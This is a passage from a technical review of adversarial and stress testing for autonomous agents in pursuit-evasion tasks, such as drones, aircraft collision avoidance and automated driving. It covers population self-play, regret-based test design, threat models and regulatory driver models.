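Adaptive stress testing deals with unreasonable opponents differently, by searching for the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that in many settings a failure can almost always be reached. For instance, an oncoming car can swerve into the agent's lane at the last moment. A tester learns little about the agent from such a crash, which is also unlikely.

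The tester supplies a probability model for everything outside the agent's control, such as wind, sensor noise and the behaviour of other vehicles. If $x_t$ is what happens at step $t$ and $s_t$ is the state, the search solves

$$\max_{x_0, x_1, \dots} \; \sum_t \log p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to the sequence ending in failure}$$

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Suppose an evader fails if the pursuer makes one turn with a probability of 1 in 100, and also fails if the pursuer makes three turns with a probability of 1 in 10 each. If everything else is equally likely, the first failure has a probability of 0.01 and the second 0.001, so the search should report the first.

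Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them how to avoid it. The warning system was the agent under test, and the other aircraft were ordinary traffic rather than pursuers. A failure was a near mid-air collision, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other.

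The simulator was too complicated for the search to control every part of it, so the search chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generators instead. Each seed fixes a set of random events that the simulator could have produced anyway, so the search could steer towards a failure without access to the simulator's internal state.

The researchers tested encounters involving two or three aircraft and reported the failures to the ACAS X development team. They also ran two simulators side by side to look for cases in which ACAS X failed and its predecessor, TCAS, did not. A tester could use the same technique to check whether a new version of an evader has a weakness that the old one lacked.

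"Most probable failure" means the most probable one found so far. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found more probable failures than tree search did.

The probability model is a more serious difficulty for pursuit tests. Air traffic records can show how often pilots make a certain turn. But an attacker who learns that a turn defeats the agent will make it every time, however rare it is in ordinary traffic. Adaptive stress testing is therefore better suited to accidental encounters than to hostile pursuit.

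The newest work more closely resembles a chase. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, train a policy that steers several ships to intercept another ship, whose collision-avoidance system is under test. The policy has a memory of earlier observations because it doesn't have access to the full state of the simulation. Its reward encourages interception but discourages abrupt changes of course, to keep the intercepting ships' behaviour realistic. The policy remained effective against another version of the collision-avoidance system.

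Reusing an old opponent this way saves time, but the result is informative mainly when that opponent still wins. The ring adversary won 0 of 50 games, so the repair looked successful until the adversary was retrained.

### What each search supports

| Method | What the search maximises | What a discovered failure supports |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial policy | The agent's failure rate | An opponent that took this much effort to find beats this agent this often |
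| Reusable adversarial agent | The size of the failure, while the opponent obeys the rules | An opponent within these rules can make the agent fail, perhaps from other starts too |
| Adaptive stress testing | The probability of a sequence that ends in failure | This is the likeliest failure found, if the probability model is right |

None of these searches estimates how often the agent will fail in use, which requires a separate calculation. Even adaptive stress testing gives the probability of only one failure sequence, and an agent may have many rarer failures that together occur more often.

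An agent that survives the worst pursuer found may still fail against easier ones. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) argues that, in autonomous driving, passing the most critical test doesn't generally imply passing less critical ones. Some of the quadrotor evaders described earlier had a similar problem with a simple scripted pursuer.

### Failure rate against search effort

A search may fail because of the searcher's weakness rather than the agent's strength. During the nine rounds of attack and defence in Go, the adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the programs they had trained to beat, which could have made those programs look robust. But the final adversary beat all three, and Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck.

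The settings of the search also matter. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tried 432 configurations of one attack method on six defended agents. These attackers interfere with what an agent observes instead of playing against it, but they also have to learn a policy. The strongest 5% of configurations for each agent, about 22 of them, overlapped little between agents. A search with settings borrowed from another study may therefore fail only because it is poorly tuned.

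For these reasons, testers should report their search effort with each result. If $F(n)$ is the highest failure rate that any pursuer achieves after a total search effort of $n$, a graph of $F$ against $n$ shows whether the agent fails almost at once, only after a long search, or not within the budget. Tseng and colleagues similarly define one kind of robustness as the amount of computing needed to train an adversary that beats the agent.

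Their own results show why one point on the graph isn't enough. After 500 days of computing on a single graphics processor, a new adversary won more than 60% of games against the nine-round program at 256 visits. The original ring adversary had needed longer than that to learn to beat the undefended program. But at 4,096 visits, the new adversary levelled off at winning 4% of games after about 1,400 days. Each setting needs its own curve, because the defence looks useless at 256 visits and fairly effective at 4,096.

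The effort should include tuning, but the figure of less than 3% for the robot attacks counts only the final training runs. Gleave and colleagues chose their settings partly through a random search of 100 samples. If each sample had trained for the full 20 million steps, the tuning would have taken 2 billion steps, more than any of the attacked agents had trained for. They reused the settings for every attack, which reduced the tuning per agent, but someone testing only one agent would have to do all of it.

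A tester who trains many pursuers and reports the best should also rerun that pursuer on new starts. If 20 pursuers each have a true catch rate of 10% and each runs 100 chases, the luckiest will probably catch the agent in about 16.

If training a pursuer is too slow, a faster search may be enough. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which looks for a varied set of situations that an agent handles badly, without training an opponent. For a chase, this could mean keeping the pursuer fixed and searching over starting positions. That search would miss any weakness that only a new kind of pursuer could expose.

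A tester can make a failed search more informative by first running the same search on an agent with a known weakness, such as an evader that always turns left when the pursuer gets close. If the search can't find that weakness within the budget, its failure to catch the real agent means very little. If it finds the weakness quickly, the tester can report, for example, that five training runs of 20 million steps for each of 50 settings, with black-box access, produced no pursuer that caught the real agent from more than 2% of 1,000 escapable starts.

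## Does training against harder pursuers make an agent robust?

An evader that loses to a pursuer can train against it, then against progressively stronger ones. This usually improves the evader, but if it trains only against the latest pursuer, it may lose its ability to escape earlier ones. Its robustness therefore depends heavily on which earlier pursuers are kept in training.

### Forgetting and cycling

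Suppose an evader has learned to lead a chaser in circles, and its training then moves on to interceptors. Each update now adjusts the evader's network to earn more reward against interceptors. Because the evader no longer faces chasers, these updates can overwrite the circling trick, even though it could have kept both skills. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

Cycling is a different problem because the skills are incompatible. In the room with two exits, an evader can beat each new pursuer by switching exits, yet after a hundred rounds neither the evader nor the pursuer is any harder to beat.

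Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) explain in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* when training against the latest opponent is safe. If every agent has a single rating, and results depend only on the difference between two ratings, an agent that beats the latest opponent has also improved against all the earlier ones. The researchers prove that any symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a part that follows such ratings and a cyclic part, in which an agent's wins against some opponents balance its losses to others. A chase becomes symmetric if every agent plays both roles. Most games have both parts, so an agent can improve its rating while also cycling through strategies.

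Forgetting can also make an agent perform worse when nobody is attacking it. In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026), a wind-farm controller trained in an arms race with adversaries that corrupted its sensor readings. By the fourth round, its performance had dropped sharply because it had forgotten how to run the farm with accurate sensors.

### Keeping the old opponents

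The usual remedy is to save a frozen copy of each side's policy from time to time and keep training against the whole collection, called a population. Each side then keeps practicing the skills it needed against older opponents. Training against a population also discourages cycling, because if half the pursuers guard the left exit and half guard the right, an evader gains nothing by always choosing the same one.

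Fictitious self-play, which picks evenly from all past opponents, has a mathematical guarantee for two-player zero-sum games, but the guarantee covers the mixture of all the policies, not the newest policy alone. In the room, each new evader might still always run for one exit, and only the population as a whole would be unpredictable. The drone studies below test single policies, so the guarantee does not apply to them.

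Picking opponents evenly also wastes practice on those the agent already beats. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) introduced prioritised fictitious self-play to address this. Its program, AlphaStar, learned the strategy game StarCraft II partly by playing frozen copies of itself. If AlphaStar's win rate against a copy is $x$, that copy gets a weight of $(1-x)^p$ when opponents are picked. A larger $p$ concentrates practice on the hardest opponents.

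They compared four ways to choose opponents in a simplified version of the game. The table gives each agent's Elo rating against a separate set of test agents, and its lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Training opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions, equally | 1,143 | About 70% |
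| Past versions, mostly the hardest | 1,273 | About 70% |
| Half latest, half hardest past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Agents trained against the latest version are rated almost as highly as those trained with the best method, and their forgetting shows up only in matches against old versions. The table also shows that agents trained only against past versions forgot less but were much weaker overall.

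AlphaStar's training also included exploiters, agents meant to find flaws in the main agents rather than to beat every opponent. They resemble the adversarial policies of the previous section, except that the main agents keep learning from them. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that adding exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824, which is good evidence that training against opponents built to beat an agent can make it stronger.

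Training against a population of opponents does not help in every game. *IRumAI* (2026), a study of the card game Indian rummy, found that prioritised sampling gained 3.4 percentage points against one opponent and lost 3.7 against another, compared with even sampling. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the differences may be noise. The opponents could be ranked strictly by skill, so there were no cycles to break. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, an agent that trained against its current self beat one that trained against saved versions by 1.4 to 3.2 percentage points in three comparisons. The study suggests that training against saved versions might work better over a longer run.

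### Thirteen generations of quadrotors

Sánchez Roncero and colleagues at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology provide the most thorough comparison for a chase. Their study tests both the pursuer and the evader (in the version accepted for publication in November 2026).

The pursuer first practises against evaders that hover or fly in circles and figures of eight, while the evader practises against a scripted pursuer based on Fast Response Proportional Navigation. In each of the thirteen generations that follow, a new pursuer trains against frozen evaders and a new evader trains against frozen pursuers. Both start from their predecessors' networks, and each trains for 50 million steps.

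The researchers compared three ways to choose the frozen opponents, with three complete training runs for each:

- The latest-opponent method uses only the newest one.
- The uniform method picks evenly from the whole population.
- The prioritised method favours opponents that the current policy finds difficult.

Let $w_j$ be the policy's win rate against opponent $j$, and let $N$ be the number of opponents. The prioritised method picks opponent $j$ with probability

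$$p_j = \frac{0.7}{N} + 0.3\,\frac{(1-w_j)^2}{\sum_{\ell}(1-w_\ell)^2}$$

The first term spreads 70% of practice evenly across opponents. The second divides the other 30% in proportion to the square of each opponent's difficulty, which is the share of chases the policy fails to win against it. For example, suppose the policy has three opponents and beats them in 90%, 50% and 10% of chases.

| Win rate | Difficulty | Squared difficulty | Share of the 30% | Probability of being picked |
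|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.9% | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 23.4% | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 75.7% | 0.46 |

The hardest opponent appears about twice as often as the easiest. Without the even share, the easiest would appear in fewer than 1 in 100 chases, and the policy could lose the ability to beat it. This method needs about 6% more simulation than the others because it has to measure the win rates.

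The main result is a balanced score, which is the lower of a method's two average win rates against learned opponents, one for its pursuer and one for its evader. A method with a strong pursuer and a weak evader therefore scores badly. The table gives the average score over the three training runs.

| Training method | Standard start | 60 starting geometries |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised | 0.59 | 0.44 |
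| Uniform | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Latest opponent | 0.27 | 0.15 |

In the standard start, the drones face each other about 3 metres apart. The 60 geometries vary the distance, direction and relative height. Prioritised training does best in both columns, but the uniform method's lead over the latest-opponent method shrinks from 0.13 in the standard start to 0.04 across the 60 geometries. Away from the standard start, keeping old opponents seems to have helped only a little unless the training also favoured the difficult ones.

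The scoring probably exaggerates the gaps, because each method's policies face only those of the other two methods. The prioritised policies never face other prioritised policies, while the latest-opponent policies face both sets of population-trained opponents. A fairer comparison would test every method against the same opponents. The researchers come close to this in another test, which uses evaders from all three methods and starting positions throughout the arena. The prioritised pursuer was still the best, but it caught only 43% of the evaders within 10 seconds. Doubling the time limit raised that to 44%, so running out of time was not the main reason it failed.

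### The target that stays still

Although the prioritised pursuer encountered hovering evaders in training, it catches them less often than the uniform pursuer does. The March 2026 pursuer trained by Gavin and colleagues also struggled with hovering targets, but it had probably never encountered one in training.

Sánchez Roncero and colleagues trace the problem to the sampler, which gives the hovering, circling and figure-of-eight evaders a single difficulty score, so success against some can hide failure against another. Suppose a pursuer catches the circling and figure-of-eight evaders 95% of the time and the hovering one 20% of the time. Its average win rate is 70%, so the group's squared difficulty is 0.09, whereas the hovering evader's alone would be 0.64.

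To check this explanation, the researchers ran the training three more times with a separate score for the hovering target, and the pursuer could catch it again. But a separate entry also increases the target's share of the even sampling. In the last generation, training draws the pursuer's opponents from 13 learned evaders and the shared group. If the three scripted paths are equally likely within the group, the hovering target gets at least about 1.7% of practice. With its own entry, it gets at least 4.7%. The pursuer may have recovered because of this extra practice as well as the separate score.

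The same mistake could affect an evader under test. A designer who combines the results against all the scripted pursuers into one score might not notice that the evader can no longer escape one of them. The prioritised evaders that Tang and colleagues trained became easier for a scripted pursuer to track, although the cause may be different.

The prioritised pursuer did best against the potential-field evader, which steers away from its pursuer and the walls. This evader never took part in training, but the researchers used it to choose the sampler's settings, so it was not fully unfamiliar. Some of the trials used to make that choice also included latest-opponent policies. The human pilots are the study's clearest example of unfamiliar opponents, but they flew only six chases, and the researchers treat those as a check on how the policies react, not as a contest between equally agile drones.

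The scripted pursuer is a weak test of the evader because it is slow, as well as familiar from early training. Its script limits its commanded speed to about 2.3 metres per second, while the learned evaders can exceed 3. An evader may therefore escape more because of its speed than because of what it learned about deception or timing.

### Does the learned pursuer predict?

In five real flights, the prioritised pursuer flew more directly towards where the evader would be 0.3 seconds later, if the evader kept its velocity, than towards the evader's current position. An evader flying at 1.8 metres per second covers about half a metre in that time, so the pursuer was doing more than following the evader. In simulation, hiding the evader's velocity from the pursuer slowed the pursuit and reduced the number of captures.

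Sánchez Roncero and colleagues conclude that the pursuer's interception depends on the evader's motion, but they don't claim that the pursuer makes an explicit prediction. Their caution is justified because proportional navigation steers a pursuer ahead of its target without computing a future position. Moving as if it had predicted the evader's path is therefore weak evidence that a pursuer's policy makes predictions.

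The hidden-velocity test is also harder to interpret because the pursuer needs the relative velocity for braking. Its training reward shrinks when it closes on the evader faster than 1.5 metres per second. At 2 metres per second, it receives only 22% of the capture bonus. Without the relative velocity, it has no measure of its closing speed, and its policy has no memory from which to work it out. Captures could then fall even if the pursuer never used velocity to aim ahead.

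A more direct test would be to give the pursuer a false velocity for the evader. If the evader flies left but the pursuer receives a rightward velocity, a pursuer that aims ahead should start by moving right. This would confirm that the pursuer uses velocity to aim, but would not distinguish a forecast from a steering rule such as proportional navigation.

### Three pursuers with nets

Gavin and Bronz (July 2026) also use prioritised sampling, but they give the newest opponent a larger share, half of all episodes. The other half are against earlier opponents, chosen by priority. The priority depends on whether a capture happens and how long it takes. With a limit of 10 seconds, an evader caught after 8 seconds gets 16 times the weight of one caught after 2. An evader that always crashes gets no weight, because a pursuer learns little from chasing it.

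The study compares this with training against only the latest opponent and against a fixed scripted opponent. The table repeats the catch rates given earlier and adds those for latest-opponent training. The evader is the agent under test.

| Pursuing team | Evader trained on scripted chasers | Evader trained on the latest team | Evader trained on a population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted chasers | 2.4% | 8.9% | 0.5% |
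| Fast Response rule, with avoidance | 47.0% | 64.7% | 20.0% |
| Learned, trained on the latest evader | 62.5% | 50.9% | 22.5% |
| Learned, trained on a population | 91.3% | 93.3% | 88.4% |

The population-trained evader does best against every team. Scripted chasers catch the evader trained only on the latest team more often than they catch the evader trained on scripted chasers, even though the latest team is much more agile than they are.

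Against the Fast Response rule, the evader trained on the latest team lasts the full 10 seconds in 16.4% of chases, compared with 11.7% for the evader trained on scripted chasers. It looks worse overall because its pursuers crash less often, in 18.2% of chases compared with 40.6%. The population-trained evader lasts the full 10 seconds in 40.2% of chases, so its improvement doesn't come only from pursuers crashing.

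Almost none of this helps against the strongest team, which catches all three evaders about 90% of the time. Nobody has shown how many of those captures the evaders could have avoided. The three pursuers can fly as well as the evader, and the rules penalise the evader for leaving a central volume of 12 by 12 by 6 metres, while the pursuers may use the whole arena.

Training against harder evaders also helped pursuers catch an easy one. The team trained only on a potential-field evader catches it 65.2% of the time, compared with 88.1% for the population-trained team. Gavin and Bronz describe the specialised team as reliable against its training opponent, which seems to overstate its performance. The KTH pursuer's trouble with hovering shows that this kind of transfer doesn't always happen.

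Neither study freezes its final evader and then trains a new pursuer to beat it. In the KTH study, each generation trains only against earlier ones, so no pursuer from the population methods has trained against the thirteenth evader. The results measure how well these agents handle a range of existing opponents, but not how they would do against an adversarial policy. Go programs have lost to new attackers after nine rounds of defensive training, so these agents may also be vulnerable.

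### Tag between humanoids

Population training can also produce new behaviour without steady progress. Hogg, Hyatt and colleagues (2026), in *An Adversarial Multi-Agent Pursuit Game for Locomotor Agility Pretraining*, trained simulated humanoid robots to play tag. One network plays both roles, mainly to learn agile movement, so neither the pursuer nor the evader is a finished agent under test. The pursuer wins by coming within half a metre of the evader. A player that falls over or leaves the arena loses points.

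The network trains against up to 32 frozen copies of itself, with extra weight on those that beat it. Once the collection is full, each new copy replaces the oldest, so a long enough run would bring back the risk of forgetting. Pursuing was far easier than evading, so the researchers gave the network more practice as the evader whenever evaders won fewer than half their games. Without this adjustment, training was unstable.

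The network learned to lunge, dodge and dive. Its Elo rating rose quickly for about 5,000 rounds of training, then stayed near 1,200 for the remaining 35,000 or so. Later versions still found new ways to beat old ones. The pursuer improved noticeably around round 19,000, and the evader around round 39,000. Hogg and colleagues interpret this as the advantage shifting between the two roles.

That may be right, but the rating comes only from matches between versions of the same network, so it can't show whether the later versions would do better against an unfamiliar opponent. The results also come from a single training run on flat ground, and some of the odd movements may exploit errors in the simulated physics.

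### Choosing a car from the middle of training

In an earlier study, *Learning to Play Pursuit-Evasion with Dynamic and Sensor Constraints*, Gonultas and Isler (2024) dealt with oscillation by choosing among saved policies after training. They trained a car-like pursuer and a more agile evader against each other for 15,000 episodes, with each able to see only part of its surroundings. The pursuer lost almost every chase at first, then began to dominate, and the evader responded with new tactics. After that, both agents' rewards went up and down.

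The final policy in such a run may not be the best one, and a high reward may mean only that the current opponent is poor. The researchers therefore saved both policies every 250 episodes, tested each saved policy against 64 randomly drawn opponents, and kept the ones with the best average results. This avoids choosing a policy that has just forgotten something important, but it doesn't prevent forgetting.

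A scripted chaser caught the selected evader in 1% of 250 chases, but the learned pursuer caught it in 58%. The evader tended to hide near corners and move away only when the pursuer came to look. With different vehicle settings, it sometimes got trapped this way even when it was clearly the more capable vehicle.

### What carries over to real vehicles

For their 42 real flights, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues used two quadrotors weighing about 40 grams each. They had varied the simulated drones' mass, thrust, drag and motor response during training to prepare the policies for differences between the simulator and the real drones. The five flights in the bottom row of the table appear in both columns because the prioritised policies flew both drones.

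| Opponent | Captures by the prioritised pursuer | Escapes by the prioritised evader |
|---|---|---|
| Hovering evader | 5 of 5 | – |
| Circling evader | 5 of 5 | – |
| Potential-field evader | 4 of 5 | – |
| Scripted pursuer | – | 2 of 2 |
| Human pilot | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Latest-opponent policy | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Uniform policy | 2 of 5 | 2 of 3 |
| Prioritised policy | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The pursuer made 27 captures in 31 flights. The evader escaped in 8 of 11 flights against other pursuers, but in none of its 5 flights against its own training partner. There were too few flights to rank the methods. Even five captures in five flights are compatible with a true capture rate of 55%.

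The rules of the real flights also favoured the pursuer more than those of the simulation. A capture counted at 15 centimetres instead of 10, which makes the target area 2.25 times as big, and the pursuer had 12 seconds instead of 10. The radius was larger because the real drones' propeller guards can touch before their centres come within 10 centimetres, whereas the simulated drones can pass through each other. The pursuer's 10 captures in 13 flights against learned evaders therefore don't mean that it flies better in reality than in the simulation, where it caught 43% of them, especially since the real flights all began from the standard start.

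The flights show that policies trained in simulation can control real drones during fast manoeuvres, both as pursuer and as evader. The pursuer reached 4.87 metres per second, and the evaders it caught accelerated at up to 18 metres per second squared. These flights are a stronger test than those by Gavin and colleagues, in which a real pursuer chased a simulated evader, because a simulated evader can't disturb the air around the pursuer or damage it in a collision. The newer net-carrying teams have flown only in simulation.

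### What perfect tracking leaves out

In the KTH flights, cameras around the arena measured both drones' positions and orientations 100 times a second, and each policy received its opponent's position and velocity whether or not a real drone could have seen it. Tang and colleagues and *MADR* (2025), another study with two real quadrotors, used similar motion-capture systems. Gonultas and Isler trained their cars with limited vision but gave the real pursuer complete information because the test area was too small for the limits to matter. A human drove the evader, so the learned evader was never tested on hardware.

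These flights leave out finding the opponent, recognising it and estimating its velocity, where even modest errors would matter. Pliska and colleagues' best filter had a velocity error of about 0.54 metres per second. Over the 0.3 seconds that fit the KTH pursuer's motion, that error would add up to 16 centimetres, slightly more than the capture radius.

An evader under test also has an unrealistic advantage, because it always has the pursuer's position, even when the pursuer is directly behind it. A drone with one forward-facing camera might never see the attack. But training gives the evader no incentive to learn to hide, because hiding doesn't work against a pursuer that sees everything. Its escape rate could therefore rise or fall when both drones have to rely on their own sensors.

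*FalconTrack* (2026) separately tests the missing part, tracking with onboard sensing. Its quadrotor follows a moving gate and a small car using its own camera, and motion capture is used only to score the results. The study did not test one quadrotor tracking another, partly for safety and partly because only one was available. According to Sánchez Roncero and colleagues, a system built by Pliska and colleagues used onboard sensing and a real net to intercept a target flying at 5 metres per second. That target accelerated at up to 4.9 metres per second squared, about a quarter of the peak that the KTH evaders reached under perfect tracking.

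## How hard should the pursuer be in a safety evaluation?

The right difficulty depends on the claim the test has to support. Suppose a company makes a drone that inspects pipelines and wants to show that other drones won't catch it. The company could be making any of three claims, and each needs a different pursuer.

| Claim | Pursuer | Result to report |
|---|---|---|
| The drone copes with the opponents it will ordinarily meet | A sample of ordinary pilots, good and bad, in realistic proportions | Average capture rate |
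| It escapes the strongest attacker it could plausibly face | Pursuers trained against it, within stated limits | Highest capture rate found, and the search effort |
| It escapes any attacker within physical limits | The worst possible pursuer, computed exactly or bounded by a proof | The starts from which escape is guaranteed |

Evidence for one claim doesn't necessarily support another. A drone that escapes every ordinary pilot may lose to one who has practised against it, and a drone that escapes the strongest attackers may still be caught by simpler ones. A guarantee against every physically possible pursuer would cover the other two claims for the starting conditions it applies to. But testers can compute such guarantees only for fairly simple chases, and if the pursuer is fast enough, the drone can't escape from any starting condition.

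### What a threat model fixes

A threat model describes the attacker's abilities, knowledge and resources. Testers can use it to turn "the strongest plausible attacker" into numbers for a simulator.

The pursuer's speed and agility should match those of real equipment, such as the fastest drone the attacker could afford. The number of pursuers also needs a limit. *World Models as Adversaries* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2026) caps the number of attacking cars in each simulated traffic scene and adds a second attacker only when a learned classifier predicts that doing so will make things worse for the car under attack.

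A pursuer's information can matter as much as its speed. The orbital chases showed that a pursuer with perfect tracking can be far stronger than one whose sensors make errors, so the threat model should include the accuracy of the attacker's sensors.

How much an attacker knows about the agent depends on whether they can get a copy. If the drone is on sale, an attacker can buy one and practise against it, but may still lack the network's weights or the reward used in training. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* assumes that attackers don't know their victims' reward, and builds a substitute from the different ways the victims can fail. Hiding the reward would give an evader little protection, since anybody can recognise a capture.

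The number of attempts means two different things. One is how often the attacker can practise, which limits the search for a good pursuer. The other is how often the attacker can try in earnest. If each real attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one capture in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If the drone has a 1% chance of being captured in each attempt, it has an 18% chance of being captured at least once in 20 attempts. To keep that total below 1%, its chance of capture would have to be below about 0.05% per attempt. An attacker who learns from each failure would succeed more often than these figures.

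### Why the hardest pursuer is a poor default

A pursuer that is too strong or too weak can't distinguish a careful evader from a careless one. Both score zero if nobody can escape the pursuer, and both escape every time if it is very weak. The hardest pursuer available is therefore a risky default, even though an agent that survives it might seem able to survive anything.

Researchers who automatically generate training tasks ran into the same difficulty. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) explain that an adversary that designs mazes and is rewarded only for the agent's failures has an incentive to build mazes whose goal is unreachable. *FREA* (2024) makes the same point about simulated traffic, where attacking cars with no limit on their aggression can cause collisions that no driver could avoid.

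### Regret

Regret is the best achievable result minus the agent's own result. If an escape counts as 1 and a capture as 0, the regret of an evader $\pi$ against a pursuer $\psi$ is

$$\text{Regret}(\pi, \psi) = \max_{\pi'} E(\pi', \psi) - E(\pi, \psi)$$

where $E$ is the escape rate. The best evader is usually unknown, so a tester replaces it with a strong reference evader. Here is an invented example in which the tester makes the pursuer steadily faster.

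| Pursuer's speed, relative to the evader's | Reference evader escapes | Agent under test escapes | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 1.0 | 99% | 95% | 0.04 |
| 1.2 | 90% | 40% | 0.50 |
| 1.4 | 20% | 5% | 0.15 |
| 1.6 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The results at a speed of 1.2 are the most useful for judging the agent's skill, because it loses half of all chases there for reasons that a better policy could fix. Its escape rate is worst at 1.6, but that result does not measure its skill.

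The agent can have zero regret and still be unsafe. At a speed of 1.6, the pursuer catches the agent every time, and an operator who expects such pursuers needs a faster drone or a different route. A safety evaluation should therefore report the capture rate alongside the regret.

Dennis and colleagues introduced regret to environment design with PAIRED, a method that trains three policies together: an adversary that designs the environment, the main agent that the developer cares about, and a second agent allied with the adversary. The adversary's reward is the second agent's score minus the main agent's. An impossible maze, for example, earns the adversary nothing because both agents fail. To score well, it has to design mazes that the second agent can solve and the main agent can't.

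*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* applies the idea to a finished agent. It uses the search method MADRID to find situations in simulated football where TiZero, a strong frozen agent, has high regret compared with several reference policies. In about 90% of these situations, a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero. A reference evader can therefore be useful even if it is worse than the agent overall.

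### What is wrong with regret estimates

PAIRED was a training method, and most of the later criticism also concerns training. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) points out that calculating regret requires the optimal policy, which is generally not available. Developers have mostly used substitutes that are easier to compute, based on the agent's own results.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested the two most common substitutes for regret on a simulated robot that navigates with a laser scanner. One averages how much better the agent did than it had forecast. The other subtracts the agent's forecasts from its best result so far on a level. Across 2,500 levels, neither reliably identified those the agent could solve only sometimes. The researchers found that such scores track the success rate instead of regret, so the agent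 keeps practising what it can already do. True regret worked well where they could calculate it.

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) explains why the old substitutes for regret miss the hardest levels. On those levels an agent usually does worse than it forecast, and it may never have had a good result to compare with. The paper's replacement measures how far the agent's prospects fall during an attempt. In a chase, the score would be high if the evader was well clear of its pursuer and then got cornered. *TRACED* (2025) keeps one of the old substitutes but adds a correction for errors in predicting what happens next.

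Another problem is that some regret can't be removed. In the room with two exits, suppose one pursuer always guards the left exit and another always guards the right. The best evader against each pursuer escapes every time. An evader that doesn't know which pursuer it faces can only pick an exit at random, so its regret is 0.5 against both, however long it trains. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that learning can stall when the adversary keeps choosing situations like these, even though the agent could still improve elsewhere. In a test, the reference evader should therefore have no more information than the agent. Otherwise, part of the regret comes only from not knowing the pursuer in advance.

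Rutherford and colleagues prefer to select training levels by learnability, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate. Learnability is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. This makes sense for training but would be dangerous in a safety test. If a reference evader always escapes from some start and the agent never does, the regret is 1 and the learnability is 0, so the tester would discard the agent's worst failure. Mead and colleagues' method has the same problem, because it treats any level that the agent has never solved as unsolvable.

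Despite these problems, researchers still use regret and have recently extended it. Nie and colleagues train a driving planner by comparing it with a frozen reference planner under the same attack. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses regret to catch agents that have learned the wrong goal. If the safe haven is nearly always in the same corner during training, an evader may learn to run to the corner instead of the haven. An adversary that seeks high regret should pick out the rare starts where the haven is somewhere else. In one of the study's maze tasks, such cases made up only 1% of the levels, and regret-based training prevented the mistake but random sampling did not.

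### The competent and careful driver

Road vehicle regulators also have to decide which failures to blame on the machine. UN Regulation 157, published by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's help. It describes three dangerous events: another car cuts in, a car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower one, or the car ahead brakes suddenly. A collision counts as preventable if a simulated "competent and careful" human driver would have avoided it.

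In one of the regulation's two driver models, the driver notices a car cutting in when it strays more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking reaches full strength, 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity, 0.6 seconds after that.

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 kilometres per hour and another car cuts in at 40. The gap shrinks by 6.4 metres before the model driver brakes, and by another 3.6 metres before the speeds match. The collision counts as preventable if the gap was more than about 10 metres when the other car began to stray. A machine that started braking after 0.5 seconds would need only about 6.4 metres. The regulation states that automated systems may be able to prevent some of the collisions it classes as unpreventable. A machine could therefore meet this standard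 and still have crashes that a better machine would avoid.

The choice of driver model strongly affects how strict the standard is. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022) introduced the regulation's other model, whose driver brakes gently in anticipation of trouble. Fewer collisions count as unpreventable under this model, so the standard is stricter.

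Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, replayed 38 real near-crashes with each model at the wheel. The driver that only reacts generally braked later than the real people had, and crashed in three cases. The anticipating driver generally braked much earlier than they had, and may be too careful. (The comparison is slightly hard on the models. Every case was a near-crash, so the real drivers had a perfect record by selection.)

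The same standard now applies more widely. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, which require performance at least as good as a competent human driver's. *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems Current State of Play* (Inside Global Tech, 2026) explains that manufacturers must present a safety case (a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence) instead of passing a fixed list of tests.

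The definition of the driver remains open. Proposed guidance listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let each manufacturer explain its own interpretation, and does not presume that any one approach is better. The rules also exclude systems that rely on modifying themselves in real time, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). This helps testers, because results for a frozen policy are of little use if the policy changes on the road.

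### Attackers that must leave a way out

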